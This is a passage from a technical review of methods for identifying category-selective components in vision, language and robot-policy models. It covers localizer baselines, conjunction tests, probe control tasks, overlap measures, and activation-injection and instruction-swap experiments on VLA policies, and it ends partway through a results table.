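The localizer had 288 greyscale pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, written words and objects, plus 144 scrambled pictures. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to each of the other five conditions, with a separate t-test and FDR correction for each comparison. This conjunction of contrasts identified units selective for each of the four categories of interest (faces, bodies, scenes and words), and their share generally increased in later layers. In layer fc6, 35.7% of units were selective for one of the four.

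Prince and colleagues then tested the fc6 units on 400 new pictures, 80 per category. These were in colour and included many kinds of object, whereas the objects in the localizer were all cars and guitars. The units kept their preferences. This is stronger evidence than a random split of the original pictures would give, because any quirk shared by all the localizer's faces, such as their lighting, would appear in both halves of the split.

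They also tried a rule with no significance test, which required the mean response to the preferred category to be at least twice the mean response to each other category, equivalent to a selectivity index of at least 0.33 in each comparison. This rule was stricter than the t-tests in some layers and more lenient in others, but the units selected by the two methods had similar average responses to the new pictures.

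Lu and Wang's comparison bears more directly on VLMs. The earlier of its two versions, *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks* (2025), compares ResNet-50, trained to classify ImageNet photographs, with a CLIP image encoder based on the same architecture. It used 40 pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, words, scrambled scenes and scrambled words. A unit had to prefer one category to each of the other five conditions at p < 0.05. These are the percentages of selective units in the last convolutional layer:

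| Network | Faces | Bodies | Scenes | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.20 | 1.80 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| CLIP | 3.78 | 2.50 | 5.98 | 2.69 |

CLIP had more selective units for every category, but in many layers ResNet's selective units had a higher selectivity index. Lu and Wang conclude that learning from language makes category selectivity more common but less specific. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of language, because CLIP was also trained on a different and much larger set of images. Many of those images probably contained writing, which alone could produce more units selective for words.

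The study describes no correction for the number of units, but requiring a unit to pass all five tests for a category gives some protection against false positives. If a unit responds equally to all six conditions, its chance of passing all five tests for a given category is only about 1 in 2,400, assuming normally distributed responses. But a unit that responds equally to faces and bodies, and far less to everything else, easily passes four of the five tests for faces and has a 2.5% chance of passing the fifth. The controls also include no ordinary objects, so a unit that responds to any compact object might be classified as face-selective.

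The earlier version describes using the same 240 pictures to select units and calculate their index, which makes the index too high. The later version, *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, uses half of its 144 pictures per category to select units and the other half to measure them. It also adds a ResNet tuned with language, which helps separate the effect of language from the other differences between ResNet and CLIP.

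### What an untrained network selects

Even a network with random weights has units that respond differently to faces and scenes. Faces and scenes differ in brightness, edges and spatial frequencies, and a random filter responds more to some of these properties than to others. Researchers run the localizer on an untrained copy of the same network to find out how much of its result comes from architecture and image statistics alone.

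When Prince and colleagues ran the localizer on an untrained AlexNet, 14.6% of the units in fc6 passed, compared with 35.7% in the trained network. The untrained network's selective units had weaker preferences, with a mean t of 6.6 instead of 13.4, and these preferences did not generalise to the colour pictures.

All of those untrained units had passed five t-tests with FDR correction. The correction limits how many units pass by chance, but units can still pass because of a consistent difference in brightness or texture between the two sets of pictures. Adding more pictures with the same difference would only make the result more statistically significant.

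We also cannot subtract 14.6 from 35.7 and attribute the 21.1% difference to training, because training changes every unit, and some units that passed with random weights may have passed for a different reason afterwards. Comparing the trained and untrained networks on new pictures with different low-level properties is more informative. It is also the only useful comparison when the researcher keeps a fixed percentage of units, such as the top 1%, because both networks then yield the same number of units.

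Lu and Wang did not test an untrained network. They argue that such networks are a poor model of the infant brain, which already has structured connections at birth. They may be right, but that doesn't justify omitting the control, because it tests the pictures and the architecture regardless of any analogy with infants.

For a robot policy, the VLM it was built from is a useful second control. If the VLM already has the same mug-selective components, robot training did not create them. If they appear only in the policy, they may have more to do with handling mugs than with recognising them.

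### Do these units behave like the brain regions?

Researchers often name units after the brain areas that the same localizer finds, such as "model FFA" for face-selective units. Janini and Cichy (2025), in *Brain-Aligned Category-Selective Features from Contrastive Learning*, tested how well such names fit a ResNet-50 trained without labels. They found its face- and scene-selective units, measured the units' responses to 5,152 pictures from 40 new conditions, and scanned 16 people viewing the same conditions. The average responses of units and brain areas had a rank correlation of 0.75 for faces and 0.92 for scenes.

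Some of the units' responses differed from those of the human brain areas. The face units did not prefer cartoon faces to objects, as the human face area does, and the scene units did not distinguish an empty room from the same room with its surfaces rearranged. Shrinking a picture from 224 to 75 pixels affected the units more than changing its category did, while changing the category had the larger effect in the brain areas. A localizer that uses only large mugs could therefore find units that barely respond to a small mug at the back of a table.

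In a conference abstract, *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) ran a standard human localizer on 35 networks and found robust category-selective units in all the trained ones but none of the untrained ones. They compared these units with nine brain regions in eight people, using responses to 515 natural photographs. The median correlation between average responses was 0.71 for the same region in different people and 0.56 for networks and brains. On a measure that compares patterns of response instead of averages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.21. No network matched the similarity between people on either measure.

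The networks' units also differed systematically from the brain regions. The human face area responds about equally to human and animal faces, and the scene area responds less when a scene contains people. The units did not reproduce either effect. Dipani and Ratan Murty also report that category-selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the responses of the corresponding brain regions.

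This seems to conflict with Prince and colleagues, who found that face areas were usually best predicted by face-selective units, and likewise for scenes and other categories. But their result depended on combining units with only a few weights, all positive, to predict each voxel. With ordinary regression, which also allows negative weights, units selective for other categories predicted these areas reasonably well too.

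The mismatches are relevant to someone studying a VLM even if its resemblance to a brain doesn't matter to them, because a component can pass a localizer for faces and then respond to other pictures in ways the name "face unit" would not suggest.

### Control tasks for probes

Probes need a different control, because a flexible one may succeed partly by memorizing its training examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the word and memorizing its label. Subtracting a probe's accuracy on these labels from its accuracy on the real ones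 gives its selectivity, in the sense that the first section described for probes. These are some of the results, in per cent and percentage points:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted the real parts of speech almost equally well, but the large nonlinear probe could also learn nearly any arbitrary labelling. Its high accuracy therefore reveals less about ELMo. Dropout, a common way to stop a network from memorizing, reduced the large probe's selectivity slightly, to 4.1.

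Low selectivity does not mean the information is missing, since all three probes read the same activations. Selectivity also depends on how easily a probe can identify the word. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe on both tasks.

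*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports the same difficulty with a method that prompts the language model instead of attaching a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can explain success on random labels.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy is therefore to memorize each word's label and guess the most common label for unfamiliar words, which is nothing like the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations. A probe gets a worse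 score if it needs many examples or a complicated rule, so no separate control task is needed.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. If every picture gets its own random label, however, no probe can do better than chance on new pictures, and the control does not measure memorization. Pictures have no direct equivalent of a word that recurs in many sentences, so the experimenter has to assign labels to something else that recurs, such as an individual mug photographed many times or a robot demonstration with many frames.

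Selectivity can be high when the activations encode only something correlated with the property, so the survey's further claim that high selectivity indicates genuine encoding of the property is too strong. Suppose half the pictures in a set show mugs, and a table appears in 90% of the mug pictures and 10% of the others. A probe that detects only tables will identify mugs with 90% accuracy. If it scores 55% on random labels for individual objects, its selectivity is 35 points, even though it cannot detect mugs.

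A control task can rule out the table only if it lets the probe use the table. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control with language models. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will produce the correct answer when the researchers copy them into another run. States from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the study's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but breaks any other link between a state and its label. Selectivity is the real probe's AUROC minus the control probe's, where AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. It was positive for all 50 probes in the main analysis and averaged 0.284 for one model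 and 0.263 for the other.

In the mug example, the researcher would shuffle the labels separately within the pictures with tables and within the pictures without them. A probe that detects only tables would then also score about 90% on the control task, so its selectivity would fall to zero.

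## How the baseline changes which components are selected

A localizer produces a list of components, and a different baseline condition can produce a different list from the same model and the same target pictures. Here are the mean responses of four invented components:

| Component | Mug | Other objects | Scrambled mug | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
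| C | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Subtracting each baseline from the response to mugs gives three contrasts per component:

| Component | Against blank | Against scrambled mug | Against other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| D | −2 | 3 | 3 |

The top two components are A and B with the blank baseline, B and C with the scrambled mug, and C and D with other objects. Only C has a positive contrast with all three baselines.

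Component A responds at least as strongly to pieces of a mug as to a whole one, so it probably follows local structure such as short edges. B responds to any object, as long as it is intact. C responds more to the mug than to anything else in the table. D also responds more to mugs than to other objects or scrambled mugs, but it is most active when the picture is blank. It may have a large positive bias that most pictures suppress strongly and mugs suppress less. The blank baseline therefore misses D and ranks A and B highest, although neither responds more to mugs than to other objects.

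### Measuring the overlap

The Jaccard index is the number of components that two sets share, divided by the number in either set. The blank and scrambled baselines share one component (B) out of three (A, B and C), so their index is 1/3. The scrambled and other-object baselines share one component (C) out of three (B, C and D), so their index is also 1/3. The blank and other-object baselines share no components, so their index is 0.

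An index is hard to interpret without a chance level. Two pairs drawn at random from four components have an average index of 0.39, so an index of 1/3 is no better than chance in this example. The chance level is far lower in a real model. If the two sets are unrelated and each contains a fraction f of the components, the index is about f/(2 − f), or 0.005 when the researcher keeps the top 1%.

Using the same mug pictures in every contrast raises the overlap, because a component that happens to respond strongly to those pictures scores well against every baseline. Even if no component has a real preference, two contrasts that share their mug pictures have a correlation of 0.5 when all the sets of pictures are equally large and equally noisy. Their top 1% lists then have an index of about 0.07, around 14 times the chance level. Using different mug pictures for each baseline removes this effect.

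Unequal set sizes limit the index in the other direction. A set of 100 components that lies entirely within a set of 1,000 gives an index of only 0.1. A significance threshold can easily produce such unequal sets. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) ran eight localizers on text-only language models, and one was more conservative than the others, often selecting less than 1% of a model's units. Keeping the same number of components for each baseline avoids the problem.

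The researcher also needs to know how much the list of selected components changes when the baseline stays the same. If two runs both use scrambled mugs as the baseline, but with different pictures, and their lists have an overlap index of 0.4, then an index of 0.35 between a scrambled-mug run and a bowl run is weak evidence that the baseline matters.

### What researchers have measured so far

Searches of the preprint literature found no study that runs the same localizer on a VLM with several baselines and reports how much the selected components overlap. The searches did not specifically target work on robot policies. CLIP's answer about face-like regions reversed when the control image changed, but that result does not show whether the selected components would also change.

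The closest work on VLMs is *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), which ran localizers on five VLMs and 11 text-only models, using one contrast for each ability. For mathematical reasoning, it used the same contrast between hard and easy arithmetic as AlKhamissi and colleagues, to find units like those in the brain's multiple-demand network, which is active during many kinds of difficult task. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) looked for the same network by comparing arithmetic with questions about short narratives. A unit that responds equally to all arithmetic would pass this contrast but fail the one between hard and easy arithmetic, so two studies can use the same name for quite different sets of units.

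Lu and Wang tested each unit in CLIP separately against every control category. They could list the units that pass each comparison and calculate the overlap to see how the choice of control changes the selection, without running the model again.

Brain imaging provides a small real example. Schwarz, Kreifelts and colleagues (2019), in *Properties of face localizer activations and their application*, scanned 80 people as they looked at faces, houses, objects and landscapes. They then averaged the responses within two parts of the fusiform gyrus, FG-2 and FG-4, which anatomists distinguish by the arrangement of their cells. The table shows where the average response to faces was significantly stronger than the response to each control:

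| Area | Against houses | Against objects | Against landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right FG-4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Left FG-4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Right FG-2 | No | No | Yes |
| Left FG-2 | No | No | Yes |

All four areas count as face-selective against landscapes, two against houses and one against objects. The Jaccard index between the sets of selected areas is 0.5 for landscapes and houses, 0.5 for houses and objects, and 0.25 for landscapes and objects. One possible reason for the differences is that the faces, houses and objects appeared on a white background, while the landscapes were ordinary outdoor scenes. The landscape contrast may therefore select areas that respond to any isolated item.

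Other studies have used different baselines to locate the fusiform face area. *Robust memory of face moral values is encoded in the human caudate* compared faces with scrambled faces, and the resulting region covered 85% of a standard atlas's fusiform face area in the right hemisphere but only 41% in the left. *No Evidence for Automatic Remapping of Stimulus Features or Location* compared faces with houses and accepted only voxels on the fusiform gyrus. Anatomical limits like this help different localizers select similar regions. Selecting the top 1% of units in a VLM involves no such limit, so the baseline may have more influence on which units are selected.

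### Requiring several contrasts at once

A conjunction counts a component as selective only if it passes every contrast. The usual method compares the component's lowest test statistic across the contrasts with the ordinary threshold. If we use raw differences instead of test statistics in the invented example, the minimums are −1 for A, 0 for B, 4 for C and −2 for D, so C is the only candidate.

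*Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic* (Nichols, Brett and colleagues, 2005) describes two equivalent ways to find components that are significant in every contrast. The researcher can threshold each contrast separately and keep the components that pass in all of them, or use each component's largest p-value across the contrasts as the p-value of the conjunction. The contrasts do not have to be independent, so they can share a set of pictures.

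Researchers have also used the minimum statistic for a much weaker test, so they should report which one they ran. *Conjunction revisited* (Friston, Penny and Glaser, 2005) explains that the null hypothesis has typically been that none of the effects exists, so rejecting it shows only that at least one does. With three independent contrasts, a component passes this test at the 0.05 level if all three p-values are below about 0.37, because 0.37³ is roughly 0.05. A component with p-values of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.3 would pass, although there is little evidence for the third effect.

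Friston, Penny and Glaser recast conjunction as a test for k or more effects, which allows rules between requiring one effect and requiring all of them. In the invented example, B, C and D all pass if the researcher counts every positive contrast as an effect and requires at least two effects out of three.

Averaging is more lenient still. *Image-Based Meta- and Mega-Analysis (IBMMA)*, a paper on software for combining brain-imaging data, describes a version of conjunction that averages the test statistics, so an effect can pass without being significant in every input. Pooling the control conditions does much the same thing. *Multivoxel Patterns in Fusiform Face Area Differentiate Faces by Sex and Race* located the face area by comparing faces with bodies, scenes, objects and scrambled objects combined. When the controls have equal weight, the contrast against the pool equals the average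 of the separate contrasts:

T − (C₁ + C₂ + C₃)/3 = [(T − C₁) + (T − C₂) + (T − C₃)]/3

For the invented components, this gives 2 for A, 4 for B, 4.3 for C and 1.3 for D. B scores almost as high as C, even though it responds equally to mugs and other objects, because its contrasts against the blank and the scrambled mug are large.

### Including a blank or resting condition

Carlin and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*, defined two face areas using a minimum-statistic conjunction. Each area had to respond more strongly to faces than to either objects or a baseline in which participants saw only a fixation cross.

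The second requirement excludes areas that only deactivate less for faces. Schwarz and colleagues found several of these, including the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex. Activity there fell below its resting level for every kind of picture, but fell less for faces. These areas still passed a conjunction of faces over houses, objects and landscapes. For example, responses of 5 to faces and 2 to houses give a contrast of 3, and so do responses of −2 to faces and −5 to houses. Without the 27 seconds of rest in their experiment, the researchers could not have distinguished these areas from areas that faces activate.

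Component D has the same pattern. Its response falls by 2 for mugs and by 5 for other objects, relative to the blank picture. Including the blank in the conjunction therefore excludes D, which is correct if the researcher wants components that mugs activate but wrong if the researcher wants components that carry information about mugs. A blank picture, like rest in fMRI, is not a true zero, so failing that one contrast is a reason to look at D's responses more closely rather than discard it automatically.

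### What a conjunction misses

A model may represent a mug through features that mugs share with other things. Suppose one component responds to handles, another to open containers and another to glazed surfaces. If the baselines are a suitcase, a wooden bowl and a ceramic tile, each component also responds to one of them. A conjunction that requires a component to pass every contrast therefore discards all three components. But only the mug activates all three, so together they distinguish it from every baseline object.

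Lu and Wang's results show how this can affect a count. In a late layer, 5.3% of the ordinary ResNet's units passed their conjunction test for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 21.8% in the language-tuned ResNet. They interpret the language-tuned network's units as broadly tuned, or responsive to several related categories. But their test excludes any unit that responds equally to faces and bodies, so it leaves out the most broadly tuned units. The remaining 78% of the language-tuned network's units must include these as well as units that respond to none of the categories.

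Each added contrast also makes a component with a real preference more likely to fail at least one. If a component has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 51% chance of passing them all. Contrasts that share target pictures are not independent, which usually reduces this loss but does not eliminate it. Something similar may have happened to FG-2 in the study by Schwarz and colleagues. Its average response passed only one of the three contrasts, but individual participants had more face-selective voxels there than expected by chance in all three.

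A conjunction gives good evidence about the components that pass it, but components that fail may still be related to the object.

### Controls that remove the effect

A control that closely resembles the target, like reversed speech in brain imaging, can remove the response the researcher is looking for. Suppose the researcher adds pictures of cups without handles, and component C averages 6 on them, the same as on mugs. C's contrast against cups is 0, and now no component passes every test. C may represent drinking vessels in general, which is still a useful finding, but a researcher who looks only for components that pass every test would report that the model has no mug-related component.

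Whether such a subtraction is an error depends on the aim. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) gives the example of the visual areas people use to read. The brain's language localizer excludes these areas because they should respond equally to sentences and non-words. This is correct if the aim is to find language areas, but a study of everything the brain uses to read would wrongly leave them out.

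Jamaa and colleagues may have used a control of this kind in their localizer for understanding other people's minds. It compared stories about false beliefs with stories about false photographs, in which a picture no longer matches reality. If a model uses the same units to track outdated beliefs and outdated pictures, the contrast excludes those units. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding a second contrast, between stories about pain and the same stories with the pain removed, and keeping only the units that both contrasts select. This would give better evidence about the remaining units, but it could not recover any that the photograph stories had excluded.

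Even a closely matched control can leave a signal for selecting components. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared grammatical sentences with matching ungrammatical ones and found that different types of agreement recruited the same units. This overlap would be unlikely if the contrast had left only noise.

Closer controls require more data. If a closer control halves the effect size d, the researcher needs four times as many images to get the same t-statistic. A series of progressively closer controls is more informative than any single control. If component C responds far more to mugs than to staplers, somewhat more to mugs than to bowls, and equally to mugs and cups, the series shows roughly how broad C's selectivity is.

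### Empty text as a resting state

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion turns random noise into a picture over a series of steps, usually guided by a prompt. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts to build a direct analogue of fMRI. Its method, CeFlune, aims to stop a generator from producing a concept by retraining only the parts that respond to it. The prompt "parachute" puts the model in its task state, and empty text, the only baseline, puts it in its resting state.

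The components are linear modules, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 264 of them, and CeFlune selected six for parachutes. To measure a module's activity, the method calculates a statistic for the module's output and subtracts the same statistic for its input. When almost no values are zero, the statistic is approximately

ψ(h) ≈ Σ|hₙ| / √(Σhₙ²)

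where h is the list of values going into or coming out of the module. This measures how evenly the activity is spread, not how strong it is. The values (3, 4) give 7/5 = 1.4, and doubling them to (6, 8) gives 14/10, which is also 1.4.

Li and colleagues record this response at every generation step and average it over 60 random seeds, so each module has one trajectory for the prompt and one for empty text. They calculate the rank correlation between the two trajectories and select the module if the correlation is not significant at the 0.05 level.

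The analogy with fMRI is weakest here, because an fMRI localizer tests for a stronger response during the task than during rest, and CeFlune does not. Suppose a module's response over four steps is 1, 2, 3, 4 with empty text and 11, 12, 13, 14 with the prompt. The prompt raises the response by 10 at every step, but the ranks match exactly, so with enough steps CeFlune would reject the module. A module whose response varies randomly around the same level in both states would probably have no significant correlation, so CeFlune would select it, even though a non-significant correlation is not evidence that the prompt changed anything.

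The resting state is a more reasonable choice. A generator still produces a picture when the prompt is empty, so both conditions include the whole process of turning noise into an image. Stable Diffusion also normally uses its predictions for empty text when it generates from a prompt, so empty text is a familiar input, unlike a plain grey patch for many VLMs. However, comparing "parachute" with no text also captures the effect of having any prompt. Li and colleagues' brain data have a similar problem. They compare one person's brain activity after the word "church" and a related picture with intervals without words or pictures. Activity towards the back of the brain was stronger after the church stimulus, but the visual cortex is there, and almost any picture would activate it.

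The overlap between concepts suggests that some of the selected modules are not specific to one concept. Li and colleagues ran the localization for 40 concepts in seven categories, and some pairs from different categories had a Jaccard index as high as 0.71. Two sets of six modules have that index when they share five, whereas two random sets of six from 264 would average about 0.01. Changing only the random seeds also changes the selection. Sets based on 30 seeds had an average index of 0.75 with the 60-seed set for the same concept, even though the 60 seeds included those 30. Another concept's prompt would be a useful second baseline. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier method, ActErase, already compares target prompts with unrelated ones.

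CeFlune's selection of modules helps, but retraining random modules achieves much of the effect. Across six concepts, detectors failed to find the concept in 14% of the original model's images and in 97% after the selected modules were retrained. When Li and colleagues retrained random modules instead, the figure was 67% with the same number of modules and 74% with about the same number of parameters. A stricter test would be to retrain the modules selected for churches and measure how often parachutes disappear. If the result were similar, the selected modules would probably be ones that respond to prompts in general.

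### Reporting a selectivity result

Researchers should name the baseline when they claim that a component is selective. Component B responds more strongly to mugs than to scrambled mugs, but calling it "selective for mugs" suggests that it also responds more strongly to mugs than to other objects, a test it would fail. If a claim rests on several contrasts, researchers should list them and state whether the component had to pass all of them.

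The report should also give the mean response to every condition, including the blank, with a measure of spread. From the contrasts alone, a reader cannot tell whether mugs activate a component or only suppress it less than the control stimuli do. With all the means, a reader can also calculate contrasts that the researcher did not choose.

Finally, the report should include the overlap between the sets that each baseline selects. For the invented example, keeping two components each time, the table would look like this:

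| Baseline | Blank | Scrambled mug | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Scrambled mug | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Other objects | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

In a table of overlaps between the components selected under different baselines, the diagonal is always 1 if it compares each set with itself. A more useful diagonal shows the overlap between two runs that use the same baseline and different pictures. The caption should give the overlap expected by chance and the number of components in each set.

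*Language Unalignability* (2026) has a table of this kind for sets of neurons in language models, although its sets differ in target language rather than baseline. Averaged over nine models, the index was 0.336 between the set for Filipino and a set for five related languages that included Filipino, and 0.000 between the set for Yami, an Austronesian language of Taiwan, and a negative control. The paper also shows the index for each model, because an average could hide a model with an unusual result.

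## Separating the object from its location, scene and instruction in robot policies

Photographs show mugs on shelves, in sinks and in people's hands. In a set of robot demonstrations, a mug may appear only on the left side of one table, always with the instruction to pick it up, and the arm always reaches left. Suppose a researcher compares these demonstrations with others in which the arm picks up a bowl on the right side of a second table. If the influences on a component simply add up, the contrast is

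Δobject + Δposition + Δscene + Δinstruction + Δmovement

and recording more demonstrations of the same two tasks cannot split the sum into its parts.

LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark on which many policies train, has four suites of ten tasks. In the Object suite, the robot picks up and places a different object in each task, while the Goal suite has different goals in one shared scene. The Spatial suite varies how objects are arranged, and LIBERO-10 contains longer tasks. Policies often succeed on more than 90% of attempts, but they can fail when objects are in different positions. Grant and colleagues cite a robustness benchmark on which this change reduced π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%.

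### Replaying one task in another scene

Grant and colleagues tested whether a policy's activations represent an object to look for or a place to go. They recorded the activations during a successful run of task A, then ran the policy in scene B with the instruction for task B, overwriting its activations with the recorded ones at every time step. In π0.5 they did this in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, at all 50 action positions. A policy that represented the task abstractly might look for a suitable object in scene B, while one that represented coordinates would repeat the movements of task A.

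They scored the result by using cosine similarity to compare the direction of the robot's actions with that of its actions in normal runs of A and B. The override rate is the percentage of comparisons in which A is the closer match. The main figures leave out near-ties, where the two similarities differ by 0.05 or less.

| Policy | Episodes | Override rate, near-ties excluded | Override rate, near-ties included |
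|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% |

For X-VLA and GR00T, the last column uses the gripper's velocity instead of the commanded action, and fewer episodes (2,907 and 180), so the values in that column are not fully comparable across models. Only π0.5 has a high rate under every counting method. SmolVLA's lower rate is also hard to interpret because its code allowed the researchers to replace only what each layer's feed-forward units added to the residual stream, so some information about scene B still got through.

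Two controls show that an arbitrary disturbance does not make π0.5 repeat task A. With no injection, it almost never followed A. When the researchers injected a random direction of the same size, its actions matched A more closely than B in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about the rate expected by chance.

They then repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm, with a version of π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks. The tasks included putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks.

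| Condition | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight failed trials, the arm still reached for the toy first, then went off course after failing to grip it. The researchers next moved the object 10–15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air. When two blocks had swapped places, it stacked them smoothly but in the wrong order.

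This demonstration is striking, but it is weaker evidence about how π0.5 represents objects than it seems. The action expert's 18 layers are numbered from 0, so layers 16 and 17 are the last two. Replacing their whole output leaves the live scene almost no way to affect the action. When Grant and colleagues also reused the random noise from the recorded run, the simulated policy's output matched the recorded action exactly. Even if the replaced activations meant "go to the toy", there are no later layers to work out where the toy is now.

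We can conclude that the activations at the end of the action expert specify a movement to a place. A component in the last layers that is active when a mug is in view may therefore just be part of a movement command. The policy may still represent the object in earlier layers, which are a better place to look for components that respond to mugs. Without injection, the same policy reached for the object in its new position, so some part of it must have used the current image.

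### Scoring concepts by comparing tasks

To find SAE features for a concept, Grant and colleagues use the score described in the first section, Cohen's d between tasks with and without the concept, weighted by how often the feature is active. They used 100–200 episodes per concept, but even 100 episodes of one task show only one object in one scene with one instruction, so a feature that responds to the scene scores as high as one that responds to the object. On LIBERO-10, for example, the top feature for the concept "interact" separated the tasks that use it from those that don't with 100% accuracy, but only one of the ten tasks used it. A feature for anything else unique to that task, such as its background, would do equally well.

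The researchers also ablated features in π0.5 on the Object suite. Removing a feature chosen by the concept score left success unchanged at 93%, perhaps because the feature followed something irrelevant to the task or because other features carried the same information. Removing one chosen because it predicted the robot's actions reduced success by 14 percentage points, which is not surprising, since a feature that tracks motor output probably matters whatever the object is. Across the five policies, ablating one feature had no effect on 28–92% of the concept and task combinations tested.

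### Why the test suite changes the verdict

An empty prompt seems to be a simple way to remove the instruction while keeping everything else. What it shows depends heavily on the suite, as the first section noted for OpenVLA-OFT. Three other policies that Grant and colleagues tested show the same pattern (success rates in per cent):

| Policy | Object, correct prompt | Object, empty prompt | Goal, correct prompt | Goal, empty prompt |
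|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 12.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| X-VLA | 100.0 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | 91.0 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 5.8 |

OpenVLA-OFT would appear to ignore language if tested only on the Object suite, but to depend on it if tested only on the Goal suite. In the Object suite, the objects on the table reveal the task. Every Goal task starts from the same scene, so the image does not reveal which task the researcher wants.

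The Object suite is poorly suited to finding object-selective components. Each target has its own scene, so comparing two targets also means comparing two scenes. The Goal suite holds the scene constant, but its tasks differ in movement as well as in object.

In an earlier workshop version of the study, covering three models, Grant and colleagues described vision as completely dominant. The larger study makes the more moderate claim that language matters when the picture leaves the goal unclear. Even that claim does not fit SmolVLA very well. SmolVLA succeeded on 89.2% of Object episodes with the correct prompt and on none of 500 with an empty one, although its scenes were just as informative as those of the other policies. Another version of SmolVLA, trained for the MetaWorld benchmark, lost only three points on the easy tasks. An empty prompt may simply be a strange input for some policies,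 as a blank picture is for some VLMs.

Changing the prompt can be more informative than removing it. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 episodes. Changing the object's name in the prompt while keeping the scene the same did not significantly change the gripper's final position on any of the three suites tested, though the test on Spatial used only 60 episodes. π0.5 seems to need an instruction to act reliably, but it does not use the object's name to determine where to move.

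### Naming another object in the same scene

The most direct test is to change the instruction while leaving everything on the table in place. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduced the *LIBERO-CF* benchmark, which tests policies this way. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach to compare policies' behavior with the information in their activations.

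The study used ten scenes from the Object suite, each with six objects: the original target and five others. Asking for each object in turn gave 60 combinations of scene and target. Within a scene, the starting layout, the robot's position, the type of movement and the destination stayed the same. The alternatives were all visible, within reach and present in the robot's training data. The study also included six real scenes with six objects each.

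Two of the four policies were VLAs. FastWAM and LingBot-VA were world-action models, which also learn to predict future video frames. The table shows how often each policy made a committed attempt on either object after the researchers changed the instruction:

| Setting and policy | Original target | Newly named target |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 86.5% | 13.0% |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 96.5% | 1.3% |
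| Simulation, FastWAM | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 96.3% | 1.8% |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 80.8% | 10.8% |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 94.2% | 4.2% |

A policy picking at random among the six objects would attempt the newly named one about 17% of the time. All the policies did worse, because each strongly favored the object it had learned to pick up in that scene.

The study corrupted the instructions in two other ways and measured success on the original task. One replaced each object name with a random noun, and the other replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence.

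| Policy | Suite | Original | Random noun | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Object | 98.2 | 96.6 | 64.9 |
| π0.5 | Goal | 98.0 | 81.5 | 11.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Object | 98.5 | 94.4 | 52.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Goal | 97.5 | 75.2 | 4.0 |
| FastWAM | Object | 100.0 | 92.6 | 87.0 |
| FastWAM | Goal | 97.0 | 49.0 | 4.8 |

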